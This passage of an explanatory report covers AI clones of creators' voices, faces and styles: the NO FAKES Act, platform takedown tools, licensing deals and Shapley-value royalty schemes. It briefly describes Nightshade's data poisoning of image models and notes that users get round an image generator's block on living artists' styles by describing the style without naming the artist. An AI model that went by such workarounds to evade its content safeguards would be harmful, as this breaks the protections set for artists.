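2. The platform removes it as soon as is technically and practically feasible. A site built around user uploads must also take down later uploads of the same file, which it finds by matching a digital fingerprint.
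3. The uploader can send a counter-notice, with a signature made in front of a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury and an agreement to accept a lawsuit in federal court.
4. The platform may then put the material back, after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues.

The fingerprint has to be specific enough that a false match is practically impossible, so it would catch copies of one fake song but not a new fake song in the same voice. The singer would have to find and report each new song.

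Under the bill, an individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 per work, and most companies at least $25,000. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the offender's profits if that came to more. A person who won would also recover reasonable lawyers' fees, which matters a lot to a voice actor who charges a few hundred dollars a job. A complainant could also get a subpoena from a court clerk to make a platform identify an anonymous uploader.

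The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports broadcasts; documentaries and biographical works, unless viewers would think the person had really taken part; commentary, scholarship, satire and parody; and brief or negligible uses. None of them applies to sexually explicit replicas.

### Performers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' and broadcasters' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter supporting the bill, Fuster (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, argues on its page *NO FAKES Act* that AI voices have become nearly impossible to tell from real ones. It worries about fake songs, fake endorsements, fraud and the exploitation of artists who have died. YouTube and TikTok also support the bill, according to Roll Call.

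The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms that replicas cause. The group is particularly worried about the effect on satire. NetChoice, which lobbies for technology companies, similarly objects that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid the penalties.

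The bill's details support much of this worry. A platform would risk statutory damages for wrongly leaving up a replica, but the bill sets no penalty for wrongly removing a joke. Anyone can send a notice with an electronic signature, but a satirist who wants a video back has to visit a notary. Under the existing copyright system, an electronic signature is enough for both sides, and a platform generally has to restore the material to stay protected from liability to the uploader. The bill would make restoring it optional. Platforms would owe only actual damages if they reasonably believed that something wasn't a digital replica. But a realistic parody of a politician is still a replica, so the bill's wording doesn't seem to protect a platform that makes an honest mistake about whether a video is satire.

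The bill would, however, make anyone who sent a knowingly false notice liable for at least $25,000, and it would treat a false notice as knowingly false if the sender hadn't considered the exceptions in good faith. That might deter a celebrity's lawyers from reporting every unflattering video, but only if the people whose videos they report can afford to sue.

The EFF also warns that the bill might weaken the position of the performers it is meant to help (Complete Music Update, 2026), because they can license their likeness to a studio or label. The ten-year limit on licences helps, but after a licence expires, the company could keep using replicas it had already made, as long as it kept to the old terms. A new singer with only one offer isn't in a strong position to refuse it, and the bill sets no minimum payment and doesn't require performers to have a lawyer or union when they sign.

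These objections mostly concern the takedown procedure and the licensing terms. They are much weaker against the basic idea that people should control realistic fakes of themselves, and Congress could address several of them without abandoning that idea.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office called the vote unanimous in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), although Roll Call reports that four senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate with an amendment on 24 June, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026). It went onto the Senate calendar that day as number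 446, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, asking whether the bill might cover AI videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

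The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way despite Cruz's objection. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. If this bill passed, it would take effect 180 days later and wouldn't apply to earlier conduct. People could still bring the claims about replicas that state laws, including Tennessee's, allowed as of 2 January 2025.

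### YouTube's likeness detection

Some platforms already help people find copies of themselves. YouTube's Content ID system has long compared uploads with a library of songs and films that rightsholders supply. In October 2025, YouTube began offering a similar tool for faces to members of its partner programme, the creators who earn money on the site.

To have YouTube look for videos that show their face, a creator consents to biometric processing, scans a code with a phone, photographs a government ID and records a short selfie video. YouTube uses the ID and selfie video to confirm who the person is and to build a template of their face. It then lists videos that appear to show the same face, some of which are the creator's own genuine clips. The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video, and its staff decide under its privacy rules, considering factors such as whether the video is realistic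 and whether it is satire.

The tool searches only YouTube, and at launch it matched faces but not voices, so it wouldn't have found the character that alarmed Mongeau unless the character also looked like her. To use it, creators must give a company that builds AI models the kind of data they don't want copied. Some experts worried that the sign-up terms would let Google train on the footage, and YouTube answered that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. For a creator who already has hundreds of hours of video on the site, the selfie adds little to what Google could learn, but the link between their face and a government ID is new information.

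### Consent by contract

Most performers first encounter AI replicas in a contract. SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules for film and television. A producer who scans an actor during a job must get separate consent for the replica and give a reasonably specific description of how it will appear. If the replica does work the actor could have done in person, the producer pays for the days the actor would have worked. Producers also can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required minimum number of real ones.

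These terms work because the union bargains for everyone and can strike, but most online creators have no union. To protect people who negotiate alone, California has refused since January 2025 to enforce a contract term that lets a company replace someone's work with a replica if the term doesn't describe the uses specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. Lawyers also suggest that creators ask for "no training" clauses in brand deals, or keep their likeness rights separate from the rights to a video. With such a clause, a creator who later discovers a clone can sue for breach of contract without proving they are famous.

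Some creators have instead licensed a clone of themselves, which the industry calls a digital twin. The biggest deal is that of Khaby Lame, a TikTok star with nearly 162 million followers. Early in 2026 he signed an agreement worth $975 million on paper with Rich Sparkle Holdings, which would use his twin to sell products and do brand work. Digiday reports that the company's shares have since fallen by more than 90%. If Lame took his payment in shares, as the press reported at the time, and kept them, they are now worth less than a tenth of the $975 million. Vicky Waldrip, another TikTok personality, released a clone that fans could call or message, but has already discontinued it.

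Two musicians invited others to use AI copies of their voices. In 2021 the American composer Holly Herndon released Holly+, a program that takes any recording a user uploads and re-sings it in her voice. People who used it to make artworks and sold them through the project kept half the money, while 40% went to a members' organisation that oversaw the voice and 10% to Herndon. In April 2023 the Canadian singer Grimes offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful AI song in her voice, the deal she would give any collaborator. She set up a website where people could convert their singing into her voice and arranged for a distributor to collect the money, and hundreds of songs followed.

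Neither artist has published total earnings. A million Spotify plays pay very roughly $3,000 to $4,000, so Grimes's half would come to less than $2,000, and most songs by unknown producers get far fewer plays. The schemes were probably worth more to both artists as publicity and as art than as income. Grimes also had no record label whose permission she needed, an advantage few singers share.

### Style

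Style gets less protection than a voice. The Copyright Office advised against including it in the federal right it proposed in 2024, and NO FAKES leaves it out. Copyright does stop an imitator who gets too close to a particular picture. In 1987 a New York judge ruled for the cartoonist Saul Steinberg against a film studio whose poster borrowed from his famous *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan, and he treated the similar style as part of the evidence. Steinberg could point to a specific drawing that the poster borrowed from, but an artist usually can't do that when new pictures merely look like hers.

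Artists have a slightly stronger legal claim when a company uses their names. Using an artist's name to sell a product may mislead buyers into thinking she endorses it. In 2024 a federal judge allowed that claim to proceed against the image-generation company Midjourney, whose chief executive had shared a list of thousands of artists' names.

The legal scholar Katrina Geddes has proposed strengthening artists' right to attribution instead of widening what counts as infringement. A good reason to prefer this is that all artists borrow styles, and a duty to give credit would leave them free to do so. If the law let people own styles, the largest owners would be studios with huge back catalogues and plenty of lawyers, and a young animator who drew a little like Disney would need Disney's permission.

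American law currently gives artists only a narrow right of attribution. A 1990 statute lets painters and sculptors claim authorship of their work and keep their names off work they didn't make, but it covers only originals and signed editions of up to 200 copies, which excludes most commercial illustration. A stronger law could extend either the right to claim credit or the right to refuse it. Hollie Mengert needed the right to refuse, because a stranger had put her name on an AI model trained on her drawings.

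Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on an illustrator's pictures, calls it "Velvet Storybook" and sells book covers made with it. Her name appears nowhere, so a right to refuse credit gives her nothing. A right to demand credit might help if she could prove that the model had learned from her work. She usually couldn't prove that without seeing the training data, so the law would also have to make sellers disclose it. Even then, she would get only a line of text on a web page. A few publishers might follow it and hire her, but those who wanted a cheap cover would already have one, and the credit might help the seller by showing how good the imitation was.

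Attribution is harder with a general model. If a user asks for soft watercolour and round-faced children without naming an artist, the picture draws on the work of thousands of illustrators, and there is no sensible way to credit them. Attribution would work fairly well for artists whose names are used to sell other people's pictures, and it could help fans find the original, but it wouldn't replace lost commissions. The illustrator in the "Velvet Storybook" case would do better with a copyright claim over the drawings that the seller copied to fine-tune the model.

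## Is it practical to stop AI clones?

Nobody can prevent people from making AI clones, but a clone that few people can find or buy does much less harm. Enforcement works fairly well at keeping cloned voices and faces from earning money on the big services, but badly against clones of a style. An illustrator with a good copyright claim still has to find the person who copied her drawings and decide whether he is worth suing.

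### The case for giving up

Put together from its usual parts, the argument goes like this:

1. Making a clone is cheap and takes only a few examples of someone's work.
2. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it.
3. The people who make clones are often anonymous, and they live all over the world.
4. Imitating a style is usually legal.
5. A clone usually costs one creator less than a lawsuit would.
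6. So stopping clones is impractical, and creators should put their effort into something else.

People tend to make only part of this argument in print. After Universal Music got the fake Drake song "Heart on My Sleeve" taken down in 2023, a writer on the technology site HackerNoon declared, "Pandora's box has been opened, and there is no closing it." MusicRadar described thousands of people a day training models on well-known artists, and worried that anyone could now take a voice "freely, easily and without permission". In Tobitt's *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (2026), Toshit Panigrahi, a co-founder of Tollbit, similarly calls trying to block AI crawlers from websites "in the long run, a losing game". Tollbit sells AI companies access to publishers' sites, so he has a commercial reason to think so.

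Cloning takes little money or data. Ogbogu Kalu trained a model to imitate Hollie Mengert's style with 32 pictures and less than $2. By 2020, programs could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of audio (Bukingolts, 2025, *Mimetic AI Systems*). Newer systems can also imitate someone who was never in their training data if the user supplies a sample. Even if a creator kept her work out of every training set, anyone who had saved a few of her pictures could still clone her style.

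### The darknet paper

In 2002 Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers made much the same argument about copy protection, the digital locks that record companies and film studios put on their products. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways that people share files without permission, including swapping discs with friends. They started from three assumptions: some buyers will always make an unlocked copy of anything that sells widely, people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link those people together.

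If that is right, a lock has to hold against every buyer, because one unlocked copy can supply everyone else. In *DarkNet* (2002), the blog Freedom to Tinker called this "break once, infringe anywhere". Biddle and colleagues concluded that this kind of copying would not go away.

This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI clones than to pirated films. A pirate needs somebody to break the copy protection first, but a cloner can work from whatever the creator has published. Even perfect copy protection wouldn't help an illustrator, who has to show people her pictures to get work.

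A less quoted part of the paper describes what the law had managed to stop. File sharing needs a way to add files, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a way to search. Lawyers had some success against search. The first big collections of MP3 files sat on central servers, and most disappeared soon after copyright owners sent threatening letters. Napster avoided that weakness by leaving the songs on its users' computers, but it kept a central index. A court ordered it to block copyrighted songs, and users left as the songs disappeared from the index.

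Biddle and colleagues expected people to keep sharing files within groups of friends after a crackdown, and thought these groups would be very good at supplying the top 20 songs. They advised companies to compete with piracy on "convenience and low cost", since a paid, locked file is less useful than a free, unlocked one.

### What happened to music piracy

The advice turned out well. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents in 2003 and dropped their copy protection in 2009. Spotify, which streams almost any song for a monthly fee or free with advertisements, opened in 2008. Meanwhile, record companies kept suing the businesses behind file-sharing programs and usually won. Until 2008 they also sued or threatened individual Americans, more than 30,000 in all, which made them very unpopular. A 1998 law let copyright owners send websites takedown notices, which cost far less than suing.

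*AI and the Sound of Music* (2024), an essay published by the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that American labels' revenue rose steadily from about 1982 until file sharing took off in 2000. Worldwide revenue then fell for well over a decade. Growth returned with streaming, and Political Bytes (2026) reports that global revenue reached $31.7 billion in 2025, the eleventh rise in a row. According to One Man and His Blog's *Should publishers block the AI bots?* (2025), a Napster investor told a media conference that revenue was now higher than before the disruption, and credited control over access, an exchange of value and solidarity within the industry. His comparison is true only without adjusting for inflation, because the industry's 1999 revenue of about $22 billion is more than $40 billion in today's money.

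Piracy never stopped, but paying became easier than stealing, and companies built on unlicensed songs kept losing in court. Panigrahi hopes for something similar with AI companies. He doesn't tell publishers to drop their defences, because slow and unreliable scraping makes a paid alternative, which he calls a "Spotify-like model", more attractive.

The precedent of music piracy is probably more encouraging for singers than for illustrators. Music pirates wanted particular recordings, so labels could win them back by selling those recordings on better terms. Most Drake fans likewise want Drake, and a fake is a poor substitute once they know what it is. But a small publisher who uses a clone of an illustrator's style wants a pleasant, very cheap cover and may not care who drew it, so the illustrator could win that customer back only by matching the price of software.

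### Fake songs on real artists' pages

Universal got "Heart on My Sleeve", by a producer who called himself Ghostwriter977, off the main streaming services within days of its going viral, but people had already saved it, and copies kept reappearing. *The AI Doppelgänger Dilemma*, a law article about the case, raises the concern that fans will struggle to tell the real Drake from the AI one. Universal's copyright claim relied on a sampled tag in the recording. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) suggested that Grimes, who lets other people use an AI copy of her voice, could have her software add a snippet of music she owns, so that she could get songs she objected to removed. That would work only on songs made with her own software.

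A year later, in April 2024, Drake himself released a song that used AI clones. "Taylor Made Freestyle" attacked the rapper Kendrick Lamar using imitations of Snoop Dogg and of Tupac Shakur (2Pac), who died in 1996. *AI and the Sound of Music* recounts that 2Pac's estate sent a letter demanding that Drake stop, and that he took the song down. Copies that other people had posted stayed on social media.

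A letter from the estate was enough to stop the one person who could have made serious money from the song, though it didn't erase the song. The letter worked partly because Drake is easy to find and has a lot to lose. An anonymous uploader might have ignored it.

More recent fakes often appear on an artist's own page. In July 2025 a fan congratulated the English folk singer Emily Portman on a new album she hadn't made. Someone had released AI songs under her name, and Spotify took about three weeks to remove them.

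The journalist Emanuel Maiberg showed how easy it is to release AI music under a real artist's name. For *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (2026), he made a song called "Riding High" with a simple prompt to the music generator Udio. On 10 September 2026 he released it on the official Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band, without the band's knowledge. It also appeared on the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. Independent musicians get their songs onto these services through distributors, which pass along each upload with the artist's name. Maiberg exploited a loophole in that system. Scammers do the same and collect the royalties when fans play the songs.

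"Riding High" sounded nothing like the band, so the trick relied on the band's name rather than its voice. This kind of trick is easier to stop, because a service can check who controls a page much more reliably than it can judge whether a voice is fake. In March 2026 Spotify began testing a tool that lets artists approve each release before it appears on their page, according to the OECD's *Spotify Launches Artist Profile Protection to Combat AI-Generated Music Misattribution* (2026). It opened the tool to all artists on 17 November, according to Houghton's *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (2026). Artists still have to check their releases, and the tool doesn't cover the other three services that carried Maiberg's song.

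### What the removal figures show

Since September 2025, Spotify has allowed imitations of a singer's voice only if the singer has authorised them. It said then it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in twelve months. In October 2026 it said it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations that year. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that those tracks may still be on the service, where anyone who searches can play them.

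Both figures cover spam in general, including duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short songs, so neither is a count of clones. Sony Music's figures are more useful because they concern imitations of its own artists, such as Beyoncé and Harry Styles. It had sent nearly 10,000 takedown notices by November 2023, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony Music digital chief asks Congress to close "legal loopholes"* (2023). By March 2025 it had requested more than 75,000 removals, and a year later 135,000, as Music Week reports in *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*.

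A big company like Sony can evidently find and report clones in large numbers, but nobody knows how many it misses. Its removal requests don't seem to deter people from making more, although some of the increase in reported clones may come from Sony looking harder.

Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal* reports that Dennis Kooker, the Sony executive who announced the latest figure, called deepfakes "demand-driven", because they take advantage of an artist's promotion of new music. He said that in the worst cases they can damage a release campaign. If he is right, removing most of the fakes in the first week of a release would help artists much more than removing all of them three months later.

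Fast removal also does harm, mostly to musicians without a label. Gouveia (2026) complains in *The AI Purge Has Begun* that the software can't tell who is human, so real artists are losing their songs too. Spotify admits that AI detection has limits.

### Following the money

Anonymity protects people who make clones for fun better than it protects people who do it for income, because a streaming service has to pay somebody. In what Music Week describes as the first criminal prosecution of its kind, a man pleaded guilty in New York to fraud involving thousands of AI songs that were streamed billions of times. The royalties led investigators to him, though he wasn't cloning anyone in particular. The streaming service Deezer found up to 70% of plays of fully AI-made tracks to be fraudulent, according to eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*. A service that catches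 such plays can keep the royalties without learning who uploaded the songs.

Payment companies have similar power over sites that share models, and Apple and Google have it over phone apps. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from its card payment processors. Users moved copies elsewhere, and two months later 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find by chance and harder to profit from, but it didn't cover artists' styles.

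Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but old models do fall out of use. A model like Kalu's works only with the version of Stable Diffusion that he adapted, so when people move to a better image generator, somebody has to make the clone again. That takes only an afternoon with the saved pictures, so the pictures are a more lasting problem than the model.

Large AI companies are identifiable, with offices, bank accounts and legal departments, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books. They can also restrict what their systems produce. When OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, it blocked requests for pictures in the style of a living artist but allowed the styles of whole studios. Users promptly filled social media with imitations of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Bukingolts observes that a studio's style represents the collective work of many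 people, so an exemption for studios leaves all of them open to imitation. Users can also get around the block by describing an artist's style without naming the artist, but it still makes casual imitation harder.

### Legal risk and legal cost

The law gives creators the least help with style, but some ways of copying a style can still be illegal. Fine-tuning a model on one person's works requires copying them. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who is generally sympathetic to AI training, told Fortune (2023) that if he trained a model only on Taylor Swift songs, the law "will find that problematic". The *Ross* decision makes that outcome more likely where the clone competes with the original, although a company that offers a general model can avoid the issue by training on everyone's work.

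A copyright case that goes to trial typically costs each side hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an illustrator who loses a book cover commission loses perhaps a few hundred. Suing makes sense for her only if she registered the drawings in time to claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees, or if a class action covers her work.

Sending a takedown notice is free but takes time. In *Landscape for Legislative Protections Against AI Uses of Voice*, Rosenthal, Miller and Leahy (2024) call a takedown system for voices promising, though they think singers will need more than that. The NO FAKES Act would create a national one. But a working musician without a label like Sony to search for fakes has to find each one herself.

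### Glaze and Nightshade

Illustrators can also try to make their pictures harder for models to learn from. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago offers two free programs for this. Glaze, released in 2023, makes changes that people barely notice but that alter how a model encodes a picture's style. Someone who fine-tunes a model on glazed charcoal portraits may get something closer to abstract painting. Nightshade, released in 2024, aims to damage general models. For instance, it alters pictures of dogs so that a model trained on enough of them produces cats when users ask for dogs.

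Glaze and Nightshade both worked well in their makers' tests, but within about a year and a half of each tool's release, researchers had found ways to undo much of its effect. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind found that ordinary steps, such as enlarging a picture with off-the-shelf software, removed most of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 another team built a program that recognised nearly every Nightshade picture in its tests and undid much of the change.

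Zhao's group updates Glaze and says it isn't a permanent solution. But an update can't protect a picture that somebody has already saved, and that person can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Glaze also does nothing for older, unprotected copies, or for pictures that belong to clients.

Cloaking images is still worthwhile for an artist who doesn't mind slight blemishes, which show most on flat colour. A hobbyist following a tutorial may get a bad result and give up, but a determined cloner won't.

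### Which clones the argument covers

The argument for giving up holds for clones that people make and use in private. No law or filter will stop a teenager with a downloaded model and a folder of songs from cloning a singer's voice. Fans will always share clones of famous singers, much as Biddle and colleagues expected them to keep sharing the top 20 songs.

The argument that stopping AI clones is impractical is wrong about voices and faces in commerce. Biddle and colleagues noted that piracy was less of a threat to goods sold to corporations, because corporations mostly try to stay legal. This helps voice actors, whose clients are often corporations. An advertising agency has a lot to lose by using a voice that its owner can recognise, at least where the law protects her. The main risk is a cheap voice sold under a made-up name, because the agency may not know whom it imitates.

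Illustrators and others who sell a style are in the worst position. Stopping AI clones is mostly impractical for them, except when a seller uses their names or has clearly copied their works to build the clone.

Even where clones can't be stopped, someone may still owe something for them. Bukingolts makes the related point that the absence of a law against imitating someone doesn't justify doing it. The difficulty of stopping copying has sometimes been the reason for charging for it. West Germany put a charge on tape recorders in 1965, largely because nobody could police what people recorded at home, and the money went to the people whose music home users were likely to tape.

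## How are licence fees for training priced and divided?

Even without a charge like West Germany's, AI companies already pay some rightsholders through voluntary deals with news groups, book publishers, picture agencies, record labels and, more recently, pools of websites and independent musicians. The two sides negotiate the total, and a publisher, label or platform usually decides how much of it reaches the people who made the work.

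### News and books

The largest published sums are for news. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year for Meta to use its content in AI products, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups are worth about $5 million and $3 million a year, according to press estimates. Many other deals are confidential, according to ProMarket.

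Licence fees go to whoever owns the articles, usually the reporter's employer. *Le Monde* is an exception because it shares a quarter of its AI income with its journalists.

Much of this money isn't for training. Rob Kelly has logged 99 AI licensing deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). AI companies increasingly pay to fetch articles and use them in answers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes one such scheme, which Google expanded quietly. About 100 publishers take part, and one early entrant makes more than $1 million a year, according to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026). The scheme pays small and midsize sites less than 0.1% of what they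 earn from advertising, so a site with $200,000 in advertising revenue would get less than $200.

*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reports fees as low as a tenth of a cent per page, drawing on a guide from Prebid, a group that makes advertising software for publishers. At that rate, a blogger whose pages AI companies fetched 50,000 times would earn $50.

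Books have the clearest price for training. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 a title for some of HarperCollins's older nonfiction. *How the growing market for training data is eroding the AI case* treats this figure as a benchmark for other authors. HarperCollins asked each author's permission and offered an even split, so an author who agreed got $2,500 for a three-year licence. The startup Created By Humans now signs up authors and offers their books to AI companies individually or in batches.

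That price is in the same range as the roughly $3,100 a book that Anthropic paid to settle the piracy case. Both are flat rates, so a bestseller earns the same as a book that sold 400 copies.

### Pictures and music

Shutterstock, a picture agency, licenses collections of its contributors' pictures to AI developers and pays contributors part of the revenue through its Contributor Fund, set up in 2022. Each contributor's share depends on how much material they supplied, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026).

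A typical contributor's earnings are unknown but can be roughly estimated. Shutterstock made $104 million from AI licensing in 2023 and had more than 700 million pictures, which comes to about 15 cents a picture. If it passed on a third of that, a photographer with 2,000 pictures would have received about $100 for the year. The true figure could be well above or below this, because each buyer chooses which pictures to license.

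The record label Warner Music signed licensing deals with two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, in November 2025. The companies didn't publish the sums. Warner said its artists could choose whether the services used their voices and names, but signed artists still depend on the label to say how much of the training money they get.

Independent musicians can license their recordings for AI training through their distributors. On 18 November 2026, Sonilo, a startup that generates soundtracks for videos, announced a deal with the distributor Symphonic. Artists and labels who opt in let Sonilo train on their recordings and are supposed to get a share of the money. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that the two companies disclosed neither the financial terms nor how many artists had joined.

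Under Symphonic's standard terms for AI licensing, the artist gets 80% of what Symphonic collects after costs, and Symphonic keeps 20%. There is no guaranteed minimum, so the artist's share could be very small. Artists must license everything in their account and can't freely opt in and out during the contract. Licences Symphonic has already issued can outlast the contract, and nobody can simply remove a song from a model trained on it.

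This is real consent, and better than what most creators have had. But it is more like signing a record contract than ticking a box, and an artist may first need permission from co-writers or the owners of any samples used.

### Pooled licensing for websites

A single website cannot realistically negotiate with an AI company. RSL (Really Simple Licensing) began in 2025 as a standard that lets sites state their terms for AI use through their robots.txt files. The organisation behind it also bargains for its members as a group, and is now renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the ILC as a publisher-led nonprofit that is also open to creators. It launched with more than 3,000 media brands, according to *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026).

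In November 2026 Yahoo became the collective's first customer, for an AI search engine called Scout. Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the pool. Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, wouldn't say how much, but he said that the fee depends on revenue and that the percentage rises as the licensee grows (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). That lets a small company join cheaply. Each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Scout uses and whether Scout credits it (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). An article that Scout uses only to check a fact may earn less.

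On the day of the announcement, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. On $10 billion of revenue, that would be $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Nobody is known to pay anything close to that. Spotify pays out roughly two thirds of its revenue because it depends on the labels for its music. But Yahoo could run Scout without most of the ILC's members, and the biggest AI companies haven't joined.

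### Four ways to divide a pool

Suppose a fund has $1,000 to share between a photographer with 900 stock pictures and an illustrator with 100 drawings, and customers chose the drawings six times out of ten. Equal shares give them $500 each. Payment by number of works gives the photographer $900 and the illustrator $100. Payment by use gives the photographer $400 and the illustrator $600. Payment by contribution depends on how much each person's work improved the model, which nobody can tell by looking at the files.

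Equal shares cost little to administer and are easy to check. But HITRECORD, a creative platform founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, argues in *If AI businesses use your content or data* that equal payments from a huge pool would be tiny and would give nobody a reason to do better work. It proposes putting a share of the revenue from each AI output into a pool and paying more for the works that mattered most to that output. Its benchmark for the share is YouTube's practice of sharing about half its advertising revenue. HITRECORD concedes that the technology to rank the works doesn't exist yet.

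Paying by number of works encourages people to upload junk. If somebody adds 1,000 AI-generated pictures to the $1,000 fund in an afternoon, they take $500, and the photographer's share drops to $450 and the illustrator's to $50. Chaimanowong warns that a fund like this may buy large amounts of AI material, which can also make future models worse. Software for screening out AI pictures often fails on generators it wasn't trained on, and scaling or rotating a picture can prevent detection.

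Adobe pays a bonus to people whose stock pictures trained its image generator, Firefly. It reduces the problem by basing the bonus on both how many pictures it has accepted from each person and how often customers licensed them, so junk that nobody buys earns less. Chaimanowong proposes a different remedy, in which a platform returns some revenue to a portion of its creators under a rule that needs no AI detector. In a mathematical model, this leads people to make more high-value work by hand, but the result is still only theoretical.

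Payment by use suits systems that fetch pages, because they can log which pages they read. Training processes every work in much the same way and doesn't record which ones helped the model, so paying for works according to their value requires measuring how much each one contributed.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group earns together. His method adds members one at a time and credits each with the increase in the total when they join. Because that increase depends on who has already joined, the method averages it over every possible order. The average is the member's Shapley value.

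For work *i* in a collection of *n* works:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v is the value of a model trained on a given set of works, S is the set of works that arrived before *i*, and the sum runs over all n! orders of arrival.

Take two creators. A's data alone is worth 6, B's alone is worth 2, and both together are worth 10.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 4 |
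| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

A is due 7 and B is due 3, which adds up to the full 10. Each gets more than they could have earned alone, because the two datasets are worth more together.

Now suppose the two creators are interchangeable, so that either one's data alone is worth 6 and both together are still worth only 6. Whoever comes first adds 6 and the other adds nothing, so each is due 3, the average over the two possible orders. A rule that paid each creator for the value lost by removing only their data would pay both zero, even though the model would be worthless if both were removed.

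That answers part of the companies' argument that no single work matters much, since the works may still matter a lot together.

### Shapley values for AI royalties

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed using Shapley values to divide AI royalties, as economists had already suggested for radio royalties. In 2023, Deng and Ma had proposed sharing revenue from AI music, but with a method that approximates the removal test.

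They set v, the value of a set of owners, by how much likelier a model is to produce a particular picture when those owners' works are added to the free material it trains on. They then calculate each owner's Shapley value, count any negative value as zero, and turn the results into percentages. Owners each receive their percentage of the creators' share of what a user pays for the picture.

To test this, they trained an image model on paintings by other artists and then fine-tuned it on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share, and when a picture blended several styles, the painters split the share. When a text model wrote in the style of medical abstracts, the largest share went to a collection of medical abstracts.

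Wang and colleagues also tried logos, with Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google as the four owners. When they asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four had supplied, the shares came out almost equal. They count this as a success because it favours nobody. But it is an odd way to pay people, because the shares add up to 100% even when none of the owners contributed much to the result. A real scheme would need some way to pay out less when contributions are small.

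The method can also include the developer, without whom there is no model. If a developer joins A and B in the first example, where the total is 10, the developer is due about 4.7, A about 3.7 and B about 1.7. In the example where A and B are interchangeable and the total is 6, the developer is due 4 and each creator 1.

The creators' combined share falls sharply as the number of interchangeable creators grows. With 1,000 of them, the developer would be due 99.9% of the money. If they bargained as a single body, that body would be due half. Even under a formula designed for fairness, creators therefore receive more by bargaining collectively.

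### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

An exact calculation needs a value for every possible combination of owners, and finding each value requires training a model. Four owners make 16 combinations, 30 make more than a billion, and 300 make more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large general model is trained on billions of works, and training it even once can cost many millions of dollars.

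Researchers reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders, grouping works by owner, or estimating contributions while a model trains instead of retraining it. Wang and others published a method of the last kind in 2024. Chaimanowong also describes training a second, smaller model to predict the values. Even so, Chaimanowong considers Shapley values practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers. Wang and colleagues likewise expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and say a very small owner's share would be minimal and possibly noisy.

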